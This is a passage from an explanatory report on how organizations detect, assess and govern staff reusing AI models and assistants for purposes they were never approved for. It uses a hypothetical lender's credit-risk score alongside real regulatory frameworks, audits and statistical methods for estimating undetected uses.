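The form also needs a category for use outside the approved purpose, separate from malfunctions. Without one, staff would have to file the card team's use under "wrong output", and an engineer would check the score, find that it was calculated correctly, and close the report. Staff should be able to choose the category even when nobody has been harmed, because a new use may work well for months before it goes wrong.

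The lender should look for new uses itself as well as waiting for reports. Each quarter it could visit a few teams and go through 50 recent decisions with each, much as manufacturers follow up a device at selected hospitals. It should include some teams that make consequential decisions and at least one picked at random, as it does when it samples conversations with the assistant.

### Changed performance or changed purpose

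AI regulators have borrowed many of these methods from medicine, but they apply them mostly to performance. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analyzing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and using it to check that the system still complies with the Act. The article has no equivalent of the device regulation's line about off-label use.

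The Act also deals with purpose indirectly. Providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when they manage risks. Organizations that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions and monitor its operation according to them. A bank could discover a new use this way, but only if the people monitoring the system look at what staff do with its output. By contrast, the device regulation already requires manufacturers of medical AI to look for off-label use.

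In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of medical devices that use AI. Its questions covered metrics, data sources, what should trigger a response, and how people interact with the devices. The questions about users come closest to covering repurposing, but the FDA was interested in how users' behavior affects performance. A hospital could answer them fully without mentioning doctors who use an accurate device for a different decision.

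*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. It divides drift into changes in a model's inputs, in the outcome it predicts, and in the relationship between the two. In one example, a software update to mammography equipment tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI system recalled women for further tests. Performance monitoring should catch that, but it could miss a clinic starting to use the same recall score to decide who waits longest for an appointment, because the inputs, the outcome and the relationship between them could all stay the same.

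The paper includes reliance in a hypothetical example about a model that detects early signs of Alzheimer's disease from speech. The model performs badly on unfamiliar accents, and some clinicians trust it even when standard tests contradict it. Rotalinti and colleagues present the accents as the drift. The clinicians' trust matters just as much for detecting repurposing, because they are treating an aid to detection as something closer to a final diagnosis.

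Neither the AI Act's monitoring article nor the FDA's request is aimed at detecting when a system is used for a new purpose. An organization that already monitors performance could find many such uses by regularly asking a sample of users which decisions they made with the output.

### Statements by owners and users

The easiest way to ask about new uses is to have the owner of each model confirm in writing, every few months, how people use it. This is quick and records who made the claim, but owners can only report the uses they know about. The head of customer support at the hypothetical lender would sign in good faith that the score is for support calls, unaware that another team was using it for other decisions.

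US government agencies have tried something similar with their AI inventories, with discouraging results. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires its teams to validate or update each entry at least once a year and whenever the system's purpose changes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 62 entries in the June 2025 inventory had at least one quality problem. At least a tenth of all entries did not list every business unit involved, the information that would reveal a new group of users.

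Some systems were missing altogether. Officials responsible for contractor-supplied AI told GAO that they knew about the agency's rules but not that the rules applied to them. Officials also said they hadn't known that ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI. Asking these officials to declare their AI every month would not have revealed the missing systems.

The IRS had also suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff. Its AI governance officials said they preferred a partial entry to no entry, and accepted some that gave only a name, a contact and a business unit. Such an entry gives an auditor someone to call, but it doesn't describe a use that the auditor can compare with how the system is actually used.

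The US Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that the department doesn't fully meet the cybersecurity and governance requirements for its critical AI systems, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The inspector general's report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), recommends a process for continually reviewing and updating the AI inventory.

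Better questions would also help. The hypothetical lender could ask users to list the decisions they made last month with the score's help and the people they sent it to. This would be better than asking "Do you use the score only as approved?", which encourages people to say yes. The lender should also ask teams that supposedly don't use the score what information they use to set limits or order their cases. If 40 teams each spent ten minutes on this every quarter, it would take about 27 hours a year in total. The lender could then compare the answers with its logs and look into any that don't match.

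### Interviews that start from a decision

Unlike a form, an interview allows follow-up questions. Interviewers usually start from the system and talk to the people around it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides questions for each group with a stake in an AI system, from its leaders and developers to its end users and the communities it affects. Outside assessors combine the interviews with evidence such as data and test results, then rate the system against a list of good practices.

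They tried this on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about the framework. They describe the results as early evidence that it is usable and finds problems specific to each system. Including end users is an improvement on reviews that involve only engineers, but it leaves a gap in detecting repurposing, because somebody has to know who the users are before interviewing them. At the invented lender, a list of people with a stake in the support score would leave out the debt collectors.

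The lender can avoid this by starting from a decision and working back to its inputs:

1. Pick ten recent credit-limit cuts at random.
2. Ask the person responsible for each to open the case and show how they decided it, since people leave things out when they describe their work from memory.
3. For each number or summary they looked at, ask where it came from. Then go to that person or table and ask again, until the trail reaches an original source.
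4. Ask what they would do if that information didn't arrive tomorrow.

In the invented example, tracing the source might lead back through two copied tables to the support score. The last question tests how much an employee relies on that score. An employee who would have to stop work without the score is letting it determine the decision, while one who would check the customer's balance instead is using it as one clue among several.

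Ten cases are enough to find a common use but not a rare one. If the score contributed to 30% of limit cuts, ten random cases would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If it contributed to 5%, the chance would be 40%. Interviews depend on what people are willing to say, but they sometimes reveal what documents don't. During the inspection of West Midlands Police, for example, an interviewee told inspectors that AI had been involved.

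### Audits of the US tax agency

Internal auditors can do all this with more authority, because they don't report to the model's owner and can insist on seeing records. They can also check whether the other methods work, for example by tracing some of a team's decisions to see whether its signed statement was true.

GAO's March 2026 external audit of the IRS contains an unusually clear example of a model that spread to new uses. The IRS had developed the model to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units now use it to select risk-based audits for tax noncompliance. A single inventory entry covered all three uses.

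IRS officials disagreed that these were separate uses, because all of them had a similar goal. Their view has some basis, since the model helps decide whose return to examine in each case. But a shared goal can cover very different uses, as the vague entry "supports customer management" did at the invented lender. GAO argued that the units run programs affecting different groups of taxpayers, and that separate entries would let the agency assess the risks of each use and decide whether it was high-impact. The IRS's AI policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses.

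The case may be an authorized expansion that nobody recorded separately. GAO doesn't say that the two units used the model without permission or that it works badly for them. But the agency's guidance didn't specify when expanding a model to another unit required a new entry, so an owner could follow it and still leave the expansion unrecorded.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, published another audit in September 2026, listed by Targeted News Service as *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that auditors learned from program managers and data scientists that the IRS had been checking the quality of its data, but only one of five AI use cases had documents describing how staff had tested it. Managers agreed that better records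 would probably improve decisions about risk, but they hadn't made them a priority.

Five cases can't show how common this is across an agency with hundreds of AI uses (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*), and the audit wasn't looking for repurposing. But its use of both interviews and documents was sound. Interviews alone would have left the auditors with an assurance that the checks had happened, while documents alone might have suggested that they hadn't. The missing records would also make repurposing harder to detect. If nobody wrote down which taxpayers' data a model was tested on, an auditor can't tell whether a new unit's taxpayers fall outside that group.

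The agency accepted the recommendation on data and said it had already acted on it. It also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026. An impact assessment that records which units use the output would be a good way to find others like the two GAO identified.

Auditors can also use technical evidence to decide whom to interview. For example, the invented lender's count of visits to outside AI assistants can't show what somebody used a tool for, but it gives auditors a reason to ask that person.

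### Hidden workarounds and amnesty

Staff have good reasons to keep quiet about a useful workaround. Suppose an adviser at the invented lender saves an hour a day by having the assistant summarize hardship applications. If the adviser discloses this, the lender will probably stop it and may start a disciplinary case. The adviser also has a fair chance of never being asked. The adviser's manager may prefer silence too, because the team is meeting its targets.

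A survey can estimate how common this reuse is without identifying anyone. In randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, chance determines some of the answers, so no single answer reveals what an employee did. In one version, the lender asks 600 employees to roll a die in private. Anyone who rolls a one answers yes, anyone who rolls a six answers no, and everyone else truthfully answers whether they have used the assistant to help decide a customer's case. About 100 people will say yes because of the die. If 190 say yes in total, then about 90 of the roughly 400 people who answered the question said yes, or 22.5%. The die adds noise, so the margin of error is about six percentage points, compared with about three for a direct question answered honestly by everyone. Employees who don't trust the method may still lie.

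From that figure, the lender knows how big the problem is but not where it is. To locate the unapproved uses, it needs people to come forward, and an amnesty makes that less risky. The lender could announce that anyone who describes an unapproved use by the end of January won't be disciplined for it, while uses discovered later will be handled under the normal rules. This reverses part of the adviser's calculation, because the risk of punishment now comes from staying silent.

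Aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. US pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally won't fine pilots or suspend their licenses for a violation they report within ten days, if it was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. The "inadvertent" condition wouldn't suit the lender, because people adopt workarounds on purpose. The lender would do better to protect everyone who was just trying to do their job, and exclude those who falsified records or knowingly harmed customers.

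Freedom from punishment may not be enough, because the adviser still loses an hour a day. The lender could promise to decide within, say, two weeks whether to test the new use for approval, and to consider other ways to reduce the workload. It should not promise that the use can continue in the meantime, since some disclosed uses may be hurting people.

An amnesty has drawbacks. Employees who followed the rules, and worked longer hours as a result, may resent colleagues who didn't. If the lender offered an amnesty every year, employees would learn to wait for the next one. The lender also can't promise immunity from a regulator or a customer's lawsuit, and it should say so plainly before anyone fills in the form. Learning about these uses may create legal duties for the lender, so it needs people ready to handle the disclosures before it announces the amnesty.

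## Deciding what to do when an unapproved use is found

An organization that discovers an unapproved use usually has to respond before it knows whether the use works, because testing takes weeks and staff may be using the output to decide cases every day. A sensible order is to establish the facts, judge the stakes, choose a temporary response, and then review the cases staff have already decided. If the possible harm is severe, the organization should stop the use on the first day and collect the remaining facts afterwards.

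### Establishing the facts and the stakes

Suppose the invented lender discovers that its card team cuts credit limits at a score of 60. Investigators should first suspend the automatic deletion of logs, because they will need the logs to trace the affected customers. They then need to find out what the team decides with the score, when it started, how heavily it relies on the score, and who else has a copy. Two days should be enough for rough answers. Investigators should also ask what the team used before and why it wanted the score, since the team will still have the same problem after the lender takes the score away.

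The stakes depend mainly on what an error does to a person and whether anyone can undo it. A needless support call wastes five minutes, but a needless limit cut can leave a customer unable to pay for the car repair they need to get to work, and restoring the limit a month later doesn't make up for the days they missed. The number of people matters too, but an error affecting 14 hardship applicants can be more urgent than a badly worded newsletter sent to 10,000 people. A lack of complaints shouldn't reassure the lender, because customers can't complain about a score they have never heard of.

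### Stop, restrict, allow for now, or approve

Stopping the card team's use is the right response because errors are serious and most limit cuts can wait while the lender tests the score. The lender has to switch off both the team's access to the model and the rule in the card program, or the program may keep using a copied table.

Withdrawing a tool can also hurt people. If ten advisers at the invented lender each save an hour a day by having the assistant summarize hardship applications, they would lose 200 hours over 20 working days under a ban. At an hour per application, about 200 applicants a month would wait longer for a decision, and some of them need the money for rent. Newer advisers may never have learned to work without the summaries, and a few might start summarizing applications with personal AI accounts.

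The lender could restrict this use and still keep most of the benefit. Advisers could approve an application from its summary but would have to read all of it before refusing. This guards against the worst error, a refusal based on a summary that left out an illness. In the study of AI-written clinical notes that VA OIG cited, the AI omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. If advisers approve 600 of every 1,000 applications, they still save time on those 600. Busy advisers may not follow the rule, so the lender should check that an adviser opened the full application before each refusal.

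Provisional approval lets a use continue for a fixed time while somebody tests it. The Federal Reserve says that validation generally comes before a model's first use, but accepts that a bank may have to start sooner to meet an urgent business need. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Provisional approval would suit the support team's calls to borrowers from the acquired rival, because a needless call does little harm and stopping the calls could leave struggling borrowers without help. The lender could allow the calls for three months and then end access unless a validator had approved the use.

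Some uses deserve immediate approval. If planners at the invented lender use ten totals of scores to decide how many advisers to schedule, the worst result is an understaffed or overstaffed shift. Making them wait a month for a committee would mostly discourage them from asking next time.

West Midlands Police turned Copilot off until they had guidelines. The US Department of Veterans Affairs kept its assistants available and has since enabled web search in Copilot Chat, although its guidance on clinical use isn't due until April 2027. One reason to keep them is that some clinicians may now depend on notes drafted by the assistants to get through the day's patients. But the department could have added a modest safeguard at once, such as labeling those notes, because an organization that lets a consequential use continue without limits while it drafts a policy is in practice approving that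 use.

### Why old test results do not carry over

The card team might reply that the lender has already validated the score. It has, but for support calls. In that validation, the score had a sensitivity of 75%, so it flagged three-quarters of the borrowers who later had difficulty with payments. Its specificity was 80%, so it wrongly flagged a fifth of the others. The share of flags that are correct also depends on *p*, the share of people who have difficulty:

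correct share = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Among the borrowers in the support validation, *p* was 8%. Among the card team's customers it is 2%. For 16,000 people in each group, the same score gives these results:

| | Support borrowers | Card customers |
|---|---|---|
| People who will have difficulty | 1,280 | 320 |
| Correctly flagged | 960 | 240 |
| People who will not | 14,720 | 15,680 |
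| Wrongly flagged | 2,944 | 3,136 |
| All flagged | 3,904 | 3,376 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 24.6% | 7.1% |

About one flag in four is correct for the support team, which is tolerable when the result is a telephone call. For the card team, about one in 14 is correct. The rate is lower because the card team has fewer people in difficulty to find than the support team but almost as many others to flag by mistake, not because the model has become worse.

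These figures assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not. The card team's customers have higher scores on average than the support team's borrowers, yet fewer of them run into difficulty, possibly because many pay for everything by card and clear the balance each month, and the model treats their large payments as a sign of heavy debt. If that lowered specificity to 70%, the score would wrongly flag 4,704 customers, and only about 5% of flags would be correct.

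The costs of an error also change when the flags are used for a different decision. Suppose a support call costs the invented lender $5 and early help is worth $100 to a borrower who needs it. The lender pays for every call, so calling is worthwhile if more than 5/100, or 5%, of the flags are correct. Suppose also that a correct limit cut saves the lender $400, while a wrong one costs the customer $60 in fees and more expensive borrowing. Cutting limits is then worthwhile only if more than 60/(60 + 400), or 13%, of the flags are correct. The support team's 24.6% is above both thresholds, but the card team's 7.1% is too low to justify limit cuts.

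If the card team cut the limit of everyone the score flagged, the lender would save $96,000 and its customers would lose about $188,000, but the team's accounts would record only the saving.

### What to test again

The card use needs its own validation, covering at least the following:

| What to test | Why the earlier result may not apply |
|---|---|
| Target | The model predicts difficulty with loan payments, while the card team needs to know whether a lower limit would prevent a loss |
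| Population | Card customers have different debts and a lower rate of difficulty |
| Threshold | The support team may have chosen 60 because its advisers had time for that many calls |
| Error costs | A wrong limit cut costs far more than a wrong call, and the customer pays |
| Group differences | The score may wrongly flag more people of one age, sex or ethnic group |
| Human review | An adviser reads the file before a call, but the card program may cut a limit without anyone looking |
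| Appeal | Nobody needs to appeal against an offer of help, whereas a customer whose limit falls needs a reason and someone who can restore it |

Some tests don't need to be repeated. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a similar principle in the EU's guide to its product rules, under which a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product needn't repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect. The invented lender could keep its evidence that the software calculates the score correctly and spend its time on the rows above.

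The quickest test is to calculate scores from old data for card customers as they were a year before the team began using the scores, and then see who ran into difficulty. Including customers whose limits the team has already cut would be misleading, because a cut can itself cause missed payments. A sample of 16,000 would include about 320 people who had difficulty, enough to measure sensitivity to within about five percentage points. A group that makes up a tenth of the customers would include only 32 such people, and the margin would be about 15 points. The lender would need several months of records before it could draw firm conclusions about small groups.

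Old data can't show whether cutting a limit helps. To find out, the lender could cut the limits of a random half of the flagged customers, leave the other half's alone, and compare losses and missed payments between the two groups. It should do this only if the score first performs well on the old data, because a bad rule would harm the customers whose limits are cut.

Raising the threshold might make the use acceptable. If the higher threshold still caught 40% of the card customers in difficulty, the model would need a specificity of about 97.6% for a quarter of its flags to be correct. Some models can achieve that, but the lender shouldn't assume that its own can.

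### People already affected

Stopping the rule does not restore limits that the card team has already cut. If the team cut the limits of 70% of the customers the score flagged, that was about 2,360 customers in a month, about 2,200 of whom would not have had difficulty. The lender can identify the customers whose limits it cut by matching the score log with the card system, and should do this for every month since the use began.

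Reviewing 2,360 cases at 15 minutes each would take 590 hours. The lender could immediately restore the limits of customers who had missed no payments before the cut, and have staff review the rest. It is fairer to judge customers by their payments before the cut than by their payments afterwards, for the same reason that the old data make a better test.

Some effects will have spread beyond the lender. A customer who owes $1,500 on a $5,000 limit is using 30% of it, but a cut to $2,000 raises that to 75%. Heavy use of a limit lowers many American credit scores, so another lender might have charged this customer more. The lender should correct what it reported to credit bureaus, write to the customer, and offer to cover any cost it caused. US lenders also generally have to give customers specific reasons for such a cut, so it may need to correct letters that omitted the real reason.

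Writing to everyone will worry some people and may invite lawsuits. But a customer who doesn't know about the score can't ask for compensation, so relying on complaints would mostly protect the lender. If the lender had kept no record of which decisions used the score, it couldn't identify them, just as the US Department of Veterans Affairs can't identify the notes its assistants helped to write.

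### Becoming a provider under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most duties on a system's provider, broadly the organization that develops it and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk, or if it substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

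A company can become a system's provider without changing the AI model. In Schnurr's example, a firm connects a general-purpose system it bought to a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and it becomes the provider because recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. It is less clear whether the firm becomes the provider if it gives all staff a chat assistant and people in human resources use it to summarize CVs or compare candidates. An AI agent might also take on high-risk work that nobody deliberately assigned to it, and Article 25 is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges this way.

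Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. The paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Microsoft, which sells such an assistant, but the worry is reasonable. A firm with 30 employees can't run a conformity assessment whenever somebody summarizes a CV. But a high threshold would exempt summaries that in practice determine who gets an interview.

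The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguishes a system's intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is by definition outside that purpose. An employee who breaks the rules once by ranking applicants with the assistant may only be misusing it, while a manager who makes the ranking routine seems much closer to changing its purpose. The draft isn't binding, and the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 when the draft was published.

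A deployer that becomes a provider can ask the original provider for technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. Sellers therefore have a good reason to forbid high-risk uses in their terms, which could leave a customer with a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to meet them. Under the Commission's draft, however, such a ban won't keep a system out of the high-risk category if the seller's examples or marketing promote high-risk uses.

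The invented lender built its own score, so in the EU it would already be the provider. It would still need to work out whether the card team's use had made the score high-risk. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the draft guidelines treat credit scoring as high-risk but exclude systems used exclusively for customer service or for monitoring exposures after a lender has granted credit. Using the score for support calls fits the customer service exclusion fairly well. The card team could call its limit cuts monitoring, but that argument seems weak because a cut changes how much credit a customer has.

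None of these duties applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 25 applies from the same dates as the Act's logging duties, which are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, so organizations that want to prepare early have little detailed guidance.

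The amending regulation also exempts high-risk systems already in service before the relevant date from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Repurposing a system may not involve any design change. A private lender that began using a score to cut credit limits in 2026 could therefore argue that it was exempt as long as it did not change the software. The argument would be weaker if the new use began in 2028, because the system was not high-risk when it entered service.

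### High-impact AI in US agencies

For US federal agencies, whether AI counts as high-impact depends on reliance on its output. As VA OIG explains, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 classes AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on certain matters, including health, safety, and access to credit, housing and employment.

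The same tool can therefore become high-impact when staff begin to trust it more. An agency must then apply the safeguards that the Department of Veterans Affairs applied to its AI scribe, and offer consistent remedies or appeals to the people affected. People may disagree about whether a tool's output was the "principal" basis for a decision. A clinician who edits a drafted note can say that their own judgment was the principal basis for the treatment, and an inspector can ask how many drafts the clinician changed. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies, but the hypothetical lender could sensibly ask the same question about its advisers.

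### Purpose limitation in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Under Article 5, an organization that collects personal data for one stated purpose must not use it for an incompatible purpose. If the new use isn't based on consent or a specific law, Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility: the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption.

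On these tests, the card team's use would be hard to defend. The two uses are somewhat linked, since calls and limit cuts both concern customers who might struggle to pay. But borrowers who describe an illness to get help wouldn't expect the lender to reduce their credit because of it, and a limit cut has much worse consequences than a call. Health information also has extra protection. Even if the new purpose were compatible, the lender would generally have to tell customers about it before using their data for it.

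If people rely heavily on the system's output, Article 22 of the GDPR may also apply. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Having someone approve every result without thinking is a poor safeguard, and it may also be a poor legal defense.

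### For and against repurposing

The best argument for repurposing is that it spreads useful tools quickly. The invented lender might need six months to build a new model but only three weeks to test an existing one on a second group. Employees also find uses that no central office would have thought of, because they know which parts of their work are slow. Reuse can even benefit the people affected. If the card team's old rule was wrong about 97% of the customers whose limits it cut, a score that was wrong about 93% would be an improvement, though still a bad basis for cutting limits.

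The argument against unapproved reuse is that card customers bear the risk while the lender gets the savings. When the lender approved support calls, somebody considered what an error would do to a borrower and judged the risk acceptable. Nobody did that for card customers, who took on a new risk without agreeing to it or knowing about it. Borrowers never agreed to the support calls either, and few customers want to approve every model a lender uses. But unapproved reuse also skips independent testing, notice and a way to appeal, which are the usual substitutes for asking each person.

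This is a stronger case against unreviewed repurposing than against repurposing itself. An organization can get most of the benefit with much less risk if review is quick enough that staff don't avoid it.

### An approval route that staff will use

A fast route needs a short form. The hypothetical lender could ask what staff want to decide, about whom, how much they will rely on the output, and what happens to those people if the output is wrong. An employee should be able to answer in ten minutes without knowing statistics.

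The review process also needs enough reviewers. Suppose staff propose 20 new uses a month and each review takes two days, for a total of 40 days of work. A single reviewer with 20 working days a month would fall another 20 days behind each month. If 15 of the uses are low-stakes and take an hour each, and the other five take three days each, the total is about 17 days and one reviewer can keep up. The reviewer should not report to the team that wants the use, and needs the authority to approve or reject it.

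Deadlines should depend on the stakes. If the reviewer misses a two-week deadline for a low-stakes use, the team could start provisionally. A use for consequential decisions should never start just because a deadline has passed, but if the review is late, the case should go to a senior manager. The lender could also publish its review decisions and any conditions, so that a second team with the same idea can see them.

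Some of the assessment can happen before anyone asks to reuse the system. Schnurr notes that a provider of a high-risk system can choose how broadly to define its first conformity assessment, which affects how much reassessment later changes require. The lender's validator could likewise have anticipated that the card team would want a score for payment difficulty and tested the score on card customers from the start.

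Staff will also return to a reviewer who helps with the problem behind a refused request. The card team wanted to reduce losses from customers who were about to struggle to repay. The score's flags are correct 7.1% of the time, which is too low for cutting limits but above the 5% needed to justify a call. The lender could refuse the limit cuts and offer to call the flagged card customers instead.

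## Measuring how much repurposing the checks miss

After a year of checks, the hypothetical lender might have a list of 24 unapproved uses. The list doesn't show what share of unapproved uses the checks find, because nobody knows whether the true total is closer to 25 or 200. The lender can get a rough estimate of that share by creating a few unapproved uses itself and counting how many its checks find. It can also compare what two separate checks found.

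### Planting test cases

Airports use undercover tests to measure how much their screeners miss. In 2015, ABC News reported that investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US screeners in 67 of 70 tests. A count of confiscated weapons can't show this failure rate because it leaves out the weapons that screeners miss.

At the invented lender, an engineer could test the checks by registering a new program that requests support scores for a fictitious decision, such as choosing who gets a loyalty gift. Nobody acts on the scores. The test needs a senior manager's written consent, an end date, and a coordinator outside the review team who keeps the list of planted cases. Once a reviewer has written up a suspicious use, the coordinator says whether it was a test, so that nobody spends a week investigating a planted case.

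To test the decision check, the lender needs test decisions as well as test requests. It could create 200 dummy card accounts and a rule that cuts their limits at a score of 60, while keeping them out of its financial accounts and its reports to credit bureaus. A manager who has agreed to help could also ask the assistant to rank invented hardship applicants. The lender shouldn't tempt staff who don't know about the test, for example by sending debt collectors a spreadsheet of scores to see who uses it, because someone might use the scores in a decision about a real customer.

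Suppose the hypothetical lender plants 20 uses, five of each kind, and waits 60 days:

| Planted use | Found | Median delay | Check that found most of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new program requests scores with its own credential | 5 of 5 | 1 day | Caller check |
| A new program borrows the support program's credential | 4 of 5 | 6 days | Hourly request counts |
| A rule cuts limits on dummy accounts, using a copied table | 3 of 5 | 24 days | Decision check |
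| A manager asks the assistant to rank invented applicants | 2 of 5 | Over 60 days | The assistant's own flag |

The median delay in each row is the time until the third of the five cases was discovered, so it accounts for missed cases. An average of only the discovered cases could make the lender's weakest result look like one of its best. For example, if the two assistant cases were discovered after one day and three days, their average would be two days.

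The checks found 14 of the 20 planted cases, or 70%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Finding all 20 would still leave some doubt, because checks that miss one use in ten would do that about 12% of the time. The 70% also depends on planting equal numbers of each kind. If 40% of the lender's real unapproved uses involved copied tables, 40% the assistant, and 10% each of the other two kinds, the same checks would find only 58%. The lender should therefore report each row separately.

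Planted cases may also be easier to find than real ones, because a card team that likes its score has a reason to keep quiet about it and an engineer running a test does not. Planting also makes unapproved uses less rare, and people are better at finding things they expect to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Planting cases is still worthwhile because it keeps reviewers alert, but the measured rate will probably make the checks look better than they are.

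Planted cases can also help interpret a check that finds nothing, such as the VA inspectors' search of safety reports for mentions of AI. Adding a few invented reports involving AI to a test copy of the reporting system might have shown whether its categories, and the inspectors' search, could have identified them.

### Estimating the number of unseen uses

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If half the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many bugs their reviewers missed.

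Suppose log reconciliation at the invented lender finds 18 unapproved uses, interviews find 12, and 6 appear in both lists. That makes 24 distinct uses. The logs caught 6 of the 12 uses that the interviewers found, so they seem to catch about half of all uses, and 18 is half of 36. The Lincoln–Petersen formula gives the same answer:

N = n₁n₂ / m = (18 × 12) / 6 = 36

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers that each check found, and *m* is the number that both found. The formula tends to give too high an answer when the numbers are small, and gives none at all when the lists have nothing in common. Chapman's version corrects for this:

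N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (19 × 13) / 7 − 1 ≈ 34

The lender therefore has about 34 to 36 unapproved uses, including 10 to 12 that neither check has found. The estimate is rough, since the usual margin of error for Chapman's formula runs from 24, the number already found, to about 47.

Mistakes in matching the two lists also distort the estimate. The log might show a program reading the support score, while an interviewer writes down the card team's name for the score, "limit risk". If the lender misses one such match, *m* falls to 5 and Chapman's estimate rises to 40. Both checks should also cover the same period, and the interviewers shouldn't see the log results first. If they did, they would ask about those uses, and the larger overlap would make the estimate too low.

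A more serious problem remains even if the two teams never speak. Some uses are easy for any check to see, such as a program that runs every day and that staff discuss openly. Others are hard for any check to see, such as a spreadsheet that one person opens on Fridays. Suppose the hypothetical lender really has 60 unapproved uses, of which 20 are easy to see. The logs find 70% of the easy ones and the interviews find 40%, but each check finds only 10% of the hidden ones:

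| | Easy to see | Hidden | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved uses | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Found in the logs | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Found in interviews | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Found by both, on average | 5.6 | 0.4 | 6 |

The logs again find 18 uses and the interviews find 12, with 6 on both lists, so the lender would still estimate 34 to 36 uses when the true number is 60. The interviewers mostly found uses that were easy to find, which the logs also tend to catch. Comparing the two lists therefore suggests that the logs catch half of all uses, when they catch 30%.

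Estimating the easy and hidden uses separately would fix this in principle. In practice, the two checks would usually have no hidden uses in common, leaving the lender almost nothing to base an estimate on. A third check, such as an audit, would help show whether the lists overlap more than they would by chance. The estimate can also be too high if the logs mostly find programs and the interviews mostly find spreadsheets, because the overlap will then be small. If neither check could ever find a use, such as a hardship application pasted into a personal account, no formula based on their lists will count it.

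Since checks often favor the same conspicuous uses, the lender should treat 34 as closer to a minimum than a best guess. Planted cases allow a second estimate. If the checks find 60% of planted copied-table uses and have found 6 real ones, the lender probably has about 6/0.6 = 10 real uses of that kind. This estimate is also rough, because the 60% comes from only five planted cases, but its errors have different causes from those affecting the 34.

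### Delay and reviewer time

A check that eventually finds everything may still be too slow. If a check runs at intervals of *T* and has a chance *p* of finding a given use each time, the average delay from the start of the use is

delay = T × (1/p − 1/2)

A quarterly audit that finds half of the uses it looks for takes an average of 13 × (2 − 0.5) = 19.5 weeks to detect a use. A weekly statistical test with only a 20% chance of detecting it each time takes an average of 1 × (5 − 0.5) = 4.5 weeks. The weekly test is much faster despite being weaker, provided that its chance of detection each week is independent of earlier results. Running the test more often won't help if it can't detect a use at all.

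About 2,200 wrong limit cuts a month, at $60 each, cost the invented lender's card customers about $132,000 a month, or $30,000 a week. The extra 15 weeks of delay would cost them about $450,000.

Reviewers' time is the main cost on the other side. Suppose the lender tests each caller's inputs with the population stability index, and a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each alert:

| Alarm level | Alerts a week | Reviewer-hours a week | Unapproved uses found a year | Finds per reviewer-hour |
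|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.077 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 10 | 14 | 0.027 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 50 | 16 | 0.006 |

The lender should compare alarm levels by what each additional find costs, because the level with the most finds per hour, the highest one, isn't necessarily the best. Lowering the alarm level from 0.25 to 0.10 takes 416 more hours a year and finds 6 more uses, at about 69 hours each. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.05 takes another 2,080 hours and finds 2 more, at 1,040 hours each. If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, each extra find costs about $3,500 at 0.10 and $52,000 at 0.05.

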